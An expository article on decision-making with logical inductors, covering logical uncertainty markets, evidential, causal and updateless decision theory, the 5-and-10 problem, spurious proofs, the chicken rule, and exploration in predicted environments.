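# Decision-making with logical inductors and the tension with updatelessness

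## How logical inductors form beliefs and what updateless choice means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its actions will lead to. Most of it assumes that the agent is uncertain about facts about the world, such as how a coin landed, but already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Real agents, including people and computers, need time to work out those consequences. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities as it computes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in 2016. They and others, writing mostly on online research forums, then tried to build agents that use it to make decisions.

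There is a good case that an agent should sometimes carry out a plan that looked best before it learned some fact, even when the fact makes the plan look bad. Researchers call such an agent updateless. This conflicts with how logical inductors work, since they have good judgement only because they keep learning mathematics.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. The digit is not random, and they could work it out by thought alone, whereas no amount of thought would reveal how an unseen coin landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls ignorance about the digit logical uncertainty and ignorance about the coin empirical uncertainty.

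Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic every statement implies every true statement. A reasoner who follows the rule must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

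The gap matters for decisions because other agents may be computations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a program that can read an unfamiliar program's source code and must decide whether to cooperate with it. The other program's output is a mathematical fact about its code, but the first program may have to act before it can prove what that output is.

### A market in mathematical statements

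Logical induction treats each sentence of a formal language as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, a market lists a price $P_n(\varphi)$ for each sentence φ, which is read as a probability, so a price of 10 cents means 10%. A separate deductive process supplies a finite set $D_n$ of theorems on day n. For example, $D_n$ could be every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) whose proof takes at most n characters. The deductive process is slow, and the market is meant to reach sensible prices well before the proofs arrive.

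Traders put pressure on the market's prices. A trader is an efficiently computable strategy that specifies each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices so far. "Efficiently" means that the day-n strategy can be written down in time polynomial in n. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears in the deductive process, the trader's potential loss grows by 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and it never risked more than it spent before the proof.

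Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then supplies the theorem "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if the axioms settle neither sentence alone. The trader exploits an inconsistency between the two prices and needs no knowledge of the subject matter.

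The exact definition of exploitation rests on possible worlds. A world here is any assignment of true or false to all sentences, and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything in $D_n$ under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If $T_i$ is the trader's order on day i, its possible net worths form the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\},$$

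where W values each share at $1 or $0 and the sum includes the cash spent. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that limited possible losses go with unlimited possible gains. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any market that meets it is a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes an older test of rational belief, on which nobody should be able to construct a set of bets that is sure to win against you. Here only bettors with limited computing power count.

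Traders' orders must also vary continuously with prices. Take a sentence χ that holds exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance the market. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this continuity to construct an inductor. They merge the efficient traders, each on a fixed budget, into one large trader that takes in more of them every day. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees day-n prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, so its total gain never exceeds $1. The construction is computable, but its "abysmal runtime", as they call it, makes it far too slow to use in practice. Nobody can compute in advance how long the good behaviour will take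 to set in.

### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges. If some price kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 50 forever, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make at least 10 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

The guarantee about speed is more useful than the one about limits, because a program that simply waits for proofs also gets the theorems right eventually. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be theorems that a fast program can write down, however long their proofs. Then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ approaches 1, so for large enough n the market prices the nth theorem near $1 by day n. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though the axioms do not prove this in general. The market comes to price "the output on input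 n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 long before anyone could run the program on that input.

When no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence of statements, prices converge to the frequency with which the statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for those digits to be computed in practice. If nothing a trader can compute picks out places where 7s are more or less common, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. Prices are also calibrated. Among statements priced near 80 cents, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that percentage converges.

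All of these guarantees concern the long run. The paper proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero, still leaves a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not constrain the prices on any particular early day, which is one reason an inductor has no usable prior to go back to.

Since an inductor is itself a computation, it also prices sentences about its own prices. For a sequence of sentences of the form "the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n lies between a and b", the market learns to set prices near a dollar when the sentences are true and near zero when they are false, except when the price of $\varphi_n$ is very close to a or b. This exception prevents a paradox. For a sequence of sentences like χ, each true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, prices converge to 50 cents and stay so close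 to it that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. Prices also agree with expected later prices. Once an inductor has learned the pattern, it does not price a claim at 30 cents today while expecting to price it at 60 cents next month.

Decisions call for expected values as well as probabilities. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that a formula pins down uniquely, such as the output of a long computation or the utility an agent is going to receive. Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value on day n as

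$$E_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\, P_n\big(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}\big).$$

If the market already assigns probability 1 to X = 0.65 on day 10, the estimate is 0.7, because 0.65 exceeds seven of the ten thresholds 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. The thresholds get closer together every day.

Conditional probabilities are defined by the usual ratio, $P_n(\varphi \mid \psi) = P_n(\varphi \wedge \psi)/P_n(\psi)$, with two exceptions. The definition caps the ratio at 1, because an immature market may price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, which would give a probability of 1,200 percent. It also sets the ratio to 1 whenever ψ has price zero. With these exceptions, the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the theory that takes ψ as an extra axiom. Putting conditional prices into the formula for $E_n$ gives a conditional expected value, $E_n(X \mid \psi)$. If the price of ψ is exactly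 zero, this value equals 1 for every X, which is an artefact of the convention and carries no information about what would happen if ψ were true.

### Evidential and causal choice

Philosophers disagree about which conditional estimate an agent should maximise. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box that holds $1,000. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

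Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action a that maximises $E[U \mid A=a, O=o]$, the expected utility given that the agent takes action a and has observed o. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that the agent takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both, so an EDT agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by what it causes. It maximises $E[U \mid do(A=a), O=o]$, where "do" marks an intervention in which the agent imagines setting its action directly and holds fixed everything the action does not cause. This includes yesterday's prediction. If p is the probability that the million is there, the expected payoff is $1,000,000p for taking one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for taking both. The causal agent therefore takes both and usually finds the opaque box empty.

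Defenders of CDT do not regard this as a refutation. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses a variant in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the million is guaranteed an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. The review calls this the rational choice, while granting that most people who make it leave with only $1,000. It attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the opposing view that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it. The dispute is about whether to assess an act given the situation or the disposition that helped to produce that situation.

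EDT also has problems. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an investor who faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the investor perfectly. The researcher sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. The letter explains this arrangement. An evidential investor who receives it pays, because paying indicates that there is no scandal and the loss is $100 million, while refusing indicates a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying has no effect on the scandal. Averaged over the scandal and no-scandal cases, an investor disposed to pay loses $100.2 million, and one disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million.

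### Counterfactual mugging and reflective stability

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, but both fail in counterfactual mugging, at least if the agent wants to do well on average. Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A perfectly reliable predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Omega explains the rules, and the coin has come up heads.

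Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times \$100 - \tfrac12 \times \$10 = \$45,$$

against nothing for an agent who would refuse. Omega need not be perfect, either. If its prediction is right with probability q whatever the agent is like, payers average 50q − 5 dollars and refusers 50 − 50q, so paying is the better disposition whenever q exceeds 55%.

Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can no longer get the $100, and handing over $10 gains it nothing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because their probabilities already take the heads into account. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where much of this work appeared, describes when each would have agreed to pay. An evidential agent commits at any time before it sees the coin, provided it regards its choice as correlated with Omega's prediction. A causal agent commits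 only if asked before Omega examines it. Once Omega has modeled the agent, the causal agent regards the prediction as beyond its influence and refuses, even if the coin has not yet landed. According to the page, though, either theory can give an agent reason to pay if the agent thinks it might itself be the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

An agent that wants to bind its later self has a reason to rewrite itself. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no wish to replace its own decision procedure, and Soares and Fallenstein show that CDT agents are not. In their example, a CDT agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The agent treats its copy's move as independent of its own, so defection always looks better by 1, and both copies end up with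 1. If the agent can edit its code before the copying, it will turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it can edit its code only after the copying, it declines. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but after the copying it no longer regards the copy's behavior as something it can influence.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent using causal decision theory would rewrite itself to handle predictions made after the rewrite, but would still lose to anyone who had obtained its original source code earlier. This is a weakness in the idea that a capable agent would repair its own decision theory. They add that evidential decision theory (EDT) is unstable for similar reasons.

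### Updateless decision theory

If an agent would have wanted to commit, it could simply act as though it had. Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes that idea into a procedure. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The algorithm cares about a collection of programs that might describe the universe, some of which run S. For each possible output, it forms a probability distribution $P_Y$ over the ways those programs could run if S returned Y on input X. Writing E for one combined history of all the programs and U for utility, the version now known as UDT 1.0 returns

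$$Y^* = \arg\max_{Y} \sum_{E} P_Y(E)\, U(E).$$

The sum still includes histories in which S never receives X. In counterfactual mugging, the input is "heads", but the tails branch keeps its weight of one half. Returning "pay" has an expected value of $45 and returning "refuse" has an expected value of zero, so the agent pays. In Wei Dai's version, the stakes are $100 and $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950.

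Updateless agents use their observations to choose a response, but they never remove the branches in which something else happened. In Wei Dai's example, an algorithm predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, with the earlier draws as its input. The best response to each input is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same answer ordinary Bayesian updating would give.

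UDT 1.0 optimises one response at a time, a flaw that Wei Dai himself found within a year. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in separate rooms, one red and one green. Each must press button A or button B, and each gets $100 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise. In the red room, UDT 1.0 compares S(red) = A with S(red) = B and relies on its probabilities to predict the response to green. Nothing in the problem favours either button, so the two options tie. The copy in the green room faces the same tie and breaks it by the same rule, so both press the same button, say A, and get nothing.

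UDT 1.1 repairs this by choosing a whole policy, a rule that maps every possible input to an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E), \qquad f^* = \arg\max_f EU(f), \qquad S(X) = f^*(X),$$

where f ranges over policies and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f. There are four policies in the button problem. Two of them press the same button in both rooms and earn nothing, while "A on red, B on green" and its mirror image earn each copy $100. There is still a tie, but now it is between two complete plans that both work, and both copies break it the same way because they run the same calculation.

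This failure does not require symmetry. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It receives that amount only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent is more than two-thirds sure that it would ask for $10 on the other face, and treats that response as independent of its current choice. Asking for $10 then has the higher expected value, so the agent does that, even though it could have asked for $20 on both faces. UDT 1.1 compares the policies directly and always gets $20.

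Neither formula specifies how to obtain its probabilities. Wei Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would judge what would follow, in every program the agent cares about, if S returned one output rather than another. He listed how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. A logical inductor is an obvious candidate for this subroutine, but using one is awkward because the agent must judge what would follow from an output it may be about to reject, and its beliefs about which output it will return are an input to the calculation that determines that output.

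## Estimating what an untaken action would bring

The simplest agent that uses a logical inductor makes one decision a day. On day n it runs the inductor to get the prices $P_n$, computes the expected utility $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a)$ for each available action a, and takes the action with the highest value. Here $A_n$ is the action the agent takes and $U_n$ is the utility it receives, a number between 0 and 1. Both are outputs of programs, so "$A_n = a$" is a mathematical sentence and has a price like any other. The agent computes the prices before it chooses an action, so the calculation is not circular. Researchers call this family of agents logical inductor decision theory (LIDT).

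After enough days, the inductor predicts the agent's action well, so its estimate for any other action is conditional on something that will almost certainly not happen. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that such an estimate can stay wrong forever, even in a choice that should be trivial.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Garrabrant sets the utility to the action divided by 10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The agent is

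$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } E_n(U_n \mid A_n=5) > E_n(U_n \mid A_n=10),\\ 10 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which this agent always takes the 5, although one would hope to prove that it ends up taking the 10.

The construction merges many traders into one market as usual, except that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader trades conditional contracts, which anyone can build from ordinary shares. To bet on φ given ψ, a trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells r shares of ψ, where r is the current conditional probability of φ given ψ. This combined trade costs nothing. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1 − r when φ is true and loses r when φ is false.

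The wealthy trader uses such contracts to hold the expected utility at about 0.5 given the 5 and at about 0 given the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing, because its contracts conditional on the 5 were accurately priced and those conditional on the 10 are void. It then does the same the next day. Another trader may have worked out that taking the 10 would yield a utility of 1, and may bet accordingly, but those bets are void too. Since traders can't profit from being right about the 10, they never gain the money needed to correct the estimate.

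This version assumes each day's action and utility reach the deductive process before the next day's trading. If they arrive more slowly, the trader can run the same scheme on a sparser sequence of days.

The inductor's guarantees do not prevent this. "If $A_n = 10$, then $U_n = 1$" is a theorem every day, and the market comes to price such theorems near a dollar. But the sentence is also true whenever the agent does not take the 10, so its price can be near a dollar simply because the price of "$A_n = 10$" is low. Suppose the price of "$A_n = 10$" is 0.0001 and the price of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n = 1$" is 0.000001. The theorem then has a price of about 0.9999, but the probability that the utility is 1 given that the agent takes the 10 is the ratio of the two small prices, which is 1%. Both prices tend to zero, as they should, and the logical induction criterion does not control their ratio.

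The trader has to keep the price of "$A_n = 10$" slightly above zero. If the price were exactly zero, the conditional expected utility would be 1 by the convention in the definition of conditional probability, and the agent would take the 10.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed the general problem among their open questions in 2016. They pointed out that in 1993 a mathematician could sensibly have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, anything followed from its falsehood. They saw some reason to hope that an inductor would answer such questions reasonably before a proof is found, but they did not prove it.

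It is unclear how much the wealthy trader example proves. When a commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether it was representative, Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on these problems, replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often fall back on something like worst-case analysis. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. The example shows that the criterion alone does not guarantee the right choice, but not how often an inductor would get stuck if its traders started with more equal wealth.

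### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

Agents that reason by proof had the same problem years earlier. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, gives a simple example. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its payoff is the bill it takes. It knows its own source code and the universe's. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

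Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, this agent always takes the 5. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose Q has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the 5. That makes the first half of Q true. It makes the second half true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So if Q is provable, Q is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. Writing □Q for "Q is provable", it states

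$$\Box(\Box Q \to Q) \to \Box Q.$$

Hence Q really is provable, and the agent finds the proof and leaves the 10 on the table.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the same error in agents that do not rely on proofs. The agent does not take the 10 because it looks worthless, which is itself a result of the agent not taking it. Thinking for longer does not help. Looking for short proofs first would work in this universe, where the genuine proofs are very short, so the agent would find them and take the 10. It does not work in general, because spurious proofs can be short too, and genuine proofs get longer as the universe becomes harder to predict, while spurious ones hardly grow.

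The argument requires the agent to know something about the order in which it searches for proofs. As Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains in *UDT with Known Search Order*, the agent needs this knowledge to get from "a proof of this exists" to "the agent will find it". The argument might not apply to an agent that doesn't know its own search order.

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy in 2011, and Slepnev (2011) described an agent that uses it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent can use an imaginary device to check whether any given sentence has a proof. It first checks whether its axioms prove that it will not take some action. If they do, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it finds a payoff that provably follows from each action and picks the action with the highest payoff. Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and it is known in the literature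 as the chicken rule.

The rule excludes the spurious proof as long as the axioms prove only truths. The axioms prove that taking the 10 yields 10. If they also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, they would imply that the agent does not take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so the axioms would have proved something false. The agent also never has to act on the rule, because the proof that would trigger it does not exist either.

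Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, since the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The obvious version for probabilities, taking any action that has probability zero, may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

An agent can get the same protection from the order in which it searches. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. If the axioms implied that the agent does not take some action, they would also imply, vacuously, that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which is a contradiction, or another action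 that provably leads to the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen proves that for one simple class of agents, treating a provably untaken action as though it led to the best outcome is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. The inductor's convention for conditions with price zero works in much the same way.

Eisenstat pointed out in a reply to Garrabrant's post that proofs can also solve the problem for the inductor-based agent, at least in Garrabrant's example. Suppose the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved, and its prices always respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The proof that taking the 10 yields a utility of 1 is short, so the inductor will have it in time. "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n \neq 1$" then has a price of exactly zero. The ratio is therefore correct however small the price of "$A_n = 10$" becomes, and the wealthy trader cannot change it.

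Eisenstat added that the example was only meant as an illustration. The reason to use an inductor is that an agent often lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to, and must generalise from experience. For instance, the payoff from taking the 10 might depend on a computation too long to run. The only evidence would then come from earlier days when the agent took the 10. If it has never done so, there is no evidence, and the wealthy trader can again hold the estimate at any value.

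### Exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the possibility of a hardware fault, which keeps any real agent from being certain of its own actions, makes the conditional estimate well defined but not reasonable. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but it would then be insane, and much else would go wrong. Its estimate for going right accurately describes what would happen after such damage, which doesn't help it choose a path. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier raised the same objection to adding uncertainty, which is that the estimate may reflect correlations with whatever would actually cause the agent to take the action.

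The standard remedy is to make the agent really take each action now and then. In the 5-and-10 problem, Garrabrant picks a small number ε, say 0.01, and puts two clauses in front of the original rule:

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } P_n(A_n=5) < \varepsilon,\\ 10 & \text{if } P_n(A_n=10) < \varepsilon,\\ 5 & \text{if } E_n(U_n \mid A_n=5) > E_n(U_n \mid A_n=10),\\ 10 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

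This is a version of the chicken rule that uses strong belief instead of proof. If the agent is too sure that it will not take the 10, it takes the 10.

Under this rule the price of "$A_n = 10$" cannot keep falling well below ε, because anyone who bought at such a price would collect a dollar every time. So the agent takes the 10 again and again, and each time the contracts conditional on the 10 pay out. The wealthy trader has sold claims on a high utility for almost nothing and must now honour them. Its fortune drains away to the traders who priced the 10 correctly, and the agent comes to take the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. (Strictly, Garrabrant's claim is that the running frequency of 5s keeps returning to ε or below.)

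The commenter who questioned the wealthy trader suggested bringing in new traders before each decision, with enough money to keep the market's probability for each action at ε or more without the agent having to take that action. Eisenstat replied that the wealthy trader would lose no money from this, because its contracts are void unless the agent takes the action.

Exploration uses the inductor's self-prediction as a source of randomness. Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do?* (2020) gives a simple example, an algorithm that goes left if the probability it assigns to going left is below one half, and goes right otherwise. If it went left predictably, that probability would rise and it would go right. Although the algorithm is deterministic, its choices end up behaving like fair coin flips.

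The same device can produce an exploration signal that is separate from any particular action. Let $S_n$ be a sentence that refers to its own price:

$$S_n \leftrightarrow P_n(S_n) < \varepsilon .$$

The agent explores on the days when $S_n$ is true. The sentence $S_n$ is Garrabrant and colleagues' χ with ε in place of 50 cents. Its price converges to ε because traders would buy it at any price clearly below ε and sell it at any price clearly above.

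No efficient predictor can do much better than the market either. Suppose ε is 1% and a quick rule picks out days on which $S_n$ is true 2% of the time. A trader who followed the rule could keep buying shares for about one cent each and receiving two cents on average. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out by proving that, on any infinite sequence of days that an efficient rule can pick out, the average difference between price and truth keeps returning to zero, so if it converges, its limit is zero. However, a predictor with enough computing power to calculate $P_n$ precisely can tell whether the agent is about to explore.

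The theorem does not guarantee that exploration is evenly spread. In the discussion after *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant notes that the coin-like algorithm might go left a great many times in a row. Its running frequency of lefts must keep returning to one half, but it can move away in between.

One rule for choosing an action when exploring is for the agent to take the one it least expects of itself, which has the lowest $P_n(A_n = a \mid S_n)$. Suppose there are k actions and these probabilities are clearly unequal. The agent then certainly won't take the most probable action on an exploration day, so a trader can sell that action at no risk. This trading pushes all k probabilities towards 1/k, and the price of "$S_n$ and $A_n = a$" towards ε/k. The long-run frequency follows the price, in the sense just described, and deliberate choices can only add to it, so each action keeps a frequency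 of at least ε/k. With two actions and ε at 1%, the agent takes each one at least once in 200 days on average.

The unpredictability of exploration matters for learning as well as for logic. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent could tell when it was not about to explore, it could treat those occasions as a separate case. Its ordinary decisions would then not draw on what it had learned by exploring.

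Garrabrant explains in the same discussion that letting ε shrink towards zero, so that the agent explores less as it learns more, fails for every rate of shrinkage that is quick to compute. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and consider a sequence of days so sparse that the values of ε on those days have a finite sum. On those days one trader holds the expected utility of going left at zero, a second holds the probability of going left slightly above ε, and a third holds the expected utility of going right slightly above zero. The agent never explores or goes left on these days. The second trader keeps buying a sentence that turns out false, but it loses only about ε each time, so its total loss is finite. If ε were constant, the same strategy would lose a fixed amount each day and bankrupt the trader.

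A more careful scheme does work. The agent can explore infinitely often on every sequence of days that is quick to compute, while the overall proportion of days on which it explores still falls to zero.

### LIEDT and LICDT

With exploration in place, evidential and causal decision theory each have a natural counterpart. Both agents run the inductor for n steps, and if $S_n$ is true, both take the action with the lowest $P_n(A_n = a \mid S_n)$. They differ in what they do on all the other days. The evidential agent, LIEDT, takes

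$$\arg\max_a\; E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a),$$

and the causal agent, LICDT, takes

$$\arg\max_a\; E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a \wedge S_n).$$

LIEDT estimates the utility that goes with an action, whatever led the agent to take it. LICDT uses only the occasions when the agent took the action by exploring. This resembles a randomised trial, which assigns a drug by lot because patients who choose it may differ in other ways from those who don't. An exploratory action should likewise be independent of whatever usually leads the agent to act that way. Both agents add their observations to the deductive process, so they update on observations as well as on mathematics.

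The two agents do equally well in the simplest kind of problem, where the utility depends only on the action. Suppose $U_n = u(a)$ whenever $A_n = a$, where the function $u$ is the same every day and gives each action a different value. Then both agents eventually take the best action on every day when they are not exploring.

To see why for LIEDT, take the shares that make up the conditional estimate for action a, and subtract u(a) shares of "$A_n = a$". The price of this bundle is

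$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac1n\, P_n\big(\text{“}U_n > i/n \text{ and } A_n = a\text{”}\big) \;-\; u(a)\,P_n(A_n = a).$$

If the agent does not take a, every share in the bundle is worthless. If it does take a, the utility exceeds a fraction u(a) of the thresholds, give or take 1/n, so the two parts cancel to within 1/n. The bundle is therefore worth almost nothing in every consistent world. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's prices come to satisfy linear relations of this kind, so the price of the bundle tends to zero.

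The next step is to divide by $P_n(A_n = a)$. Without exploration this could undo everything, since the divisor might shrink as fast as the error, and the wealthy trader lives off precisely that. Exploration keeps the divisor from falling below about ε/k, so the quotient tends to zero too, and

$$E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a) \to u(a).$$

Once every estimate is off by less than half the smallest gap between any two utilities, the estimates rank the actions correctly and LIEDT picks the best one. In the 5-and-10 problem the gap is 0.5, so errors below 0.25 suffice. The same proof works for LICDT with "$A_n = a$ and $S_n$" in place of "$A_n = a$", because the price of the conjunction also tends to ε/k.

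The theorem covers only problems in which nothing matters except today's action, and it does not specify how many days the agent needs. Learning from exploration also works in some problems where payoffs look random. In *What Would I Do?*, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. An agent with no exploration step can go right forever if its inductor happens to assign a near-zero probability to winning on the left. With an exploration step, the agent eventually goes left on all but a fraction ε of occasions.

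### The cost of exploring

When an agent explores, it takes its worst available action as often as any other. This does little harm in the 5-and-10 problem, where an agent with ε at 1% takes the 5 about once in 200 days and its average utility drops from 1 to 0.9975. But Garrabrant warns that exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If one of two actions is catastrophic, an agent with the same ε will take it about five times in a thousand decisions. If those occasions were independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe every time would be below 1%.

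A smaller ε postpones the disaster and slows learning by the same factor. If ε is one in a million, an agent with two actions could wait two million decisions between trials of the one it neglects. If the catastrophe is irreversible, the agent learns that the action is bad too late to use the knowledge, and the convergence theorem no longer applies because utility on later days depends on what the agent did earlier.

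People seldom need to learn in this way. A commenter on *What Would I Do?* gives the example of diving into a sewer. The universe might reward it, but nobody tries, because we assume that the world runs on simple rules and extrapolate from them. An agent that cannot make this assumption has to accept some failures as "the price of knowledge". When a listener at the talk called the exploration step awful, Garrabrant agreed but said it was the best method then available for dealing with spurious counterfactuals.

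Garrabrant considers the accidents a smaller problem than the difference between choosing an action and taking it as exploration. The same action may have different results in the two cases, especially when someone else is trying to predict what the agent will do.

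## What exploring agents do when someone predicts them

An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but it often needs to know what would happen if it took the action reliably and others came to expect it. *Predictable Exploration*, a post from the research forums, treats this mismatch as the big problem with exploration. The self-referential sentence that triggers exploration makes the problem worse because it is designed to be hard to predict.

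Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give an everyday example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. On careful days the car has fewer accidents and loses only a little time, so the experiment favours careful driving. The maker then puts many such cars on the road and has them all drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Journeys take much longer than on careful days in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

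Garrabrant built the same effect into the 5-and-10 problem by adding a large bonus for being predicted to take the 5:

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\,P_n(A_n=5)}{1000}.$$

The predictor is the agent's own inductor. If the agent reliably takes the 5 and the inductor predicts this, the utility is (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105. If the agent reliably takes the 10, the utility is 10/1000 = 0.010. The exploring agent still learns to take the 10.

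By the time the agent compares its two actions, it has already computed $p = P_n(A_n=5)$. Its estimates approach (5 + 100p)/1000 for the 5 and (10 + 100p)/1000 for the 10, so the 10 looks better by 0.005 whatever p is.

Suppose the agent starts by taking the 5 on 99% of days, which gives it a utility of 0.104 on each of those days. On the rare day when it takes the 10, p is still 0.99, because the inductor could not predict that the agent was about to explore. The agent gets 0.109 and learns to prefer the 10. As the inductor learns to predict the new behavior, p falls to about 0.01 and the agent's daily utility falls to about 0.011. Going back to the 5 for a day would yield only 0.006, so the agent has no reason to switch. If the agent takes the 5 with frequency p and the inductor predicts this correctly, its average utility is (10 + 95p)/1000. This average rises with p, but at every value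 of p the agent gets 0.005 more on a given day by taking the 10.

In the original 5-and-10 problem, the agent without exploration wrongly estimated the value of taking the 10, and exploration corrected the error. Here both estimates are accurate, so more exploration does not help. The agent correctly estimates what each action would yield today, but these estimates leave out how its habits affect the prediction.

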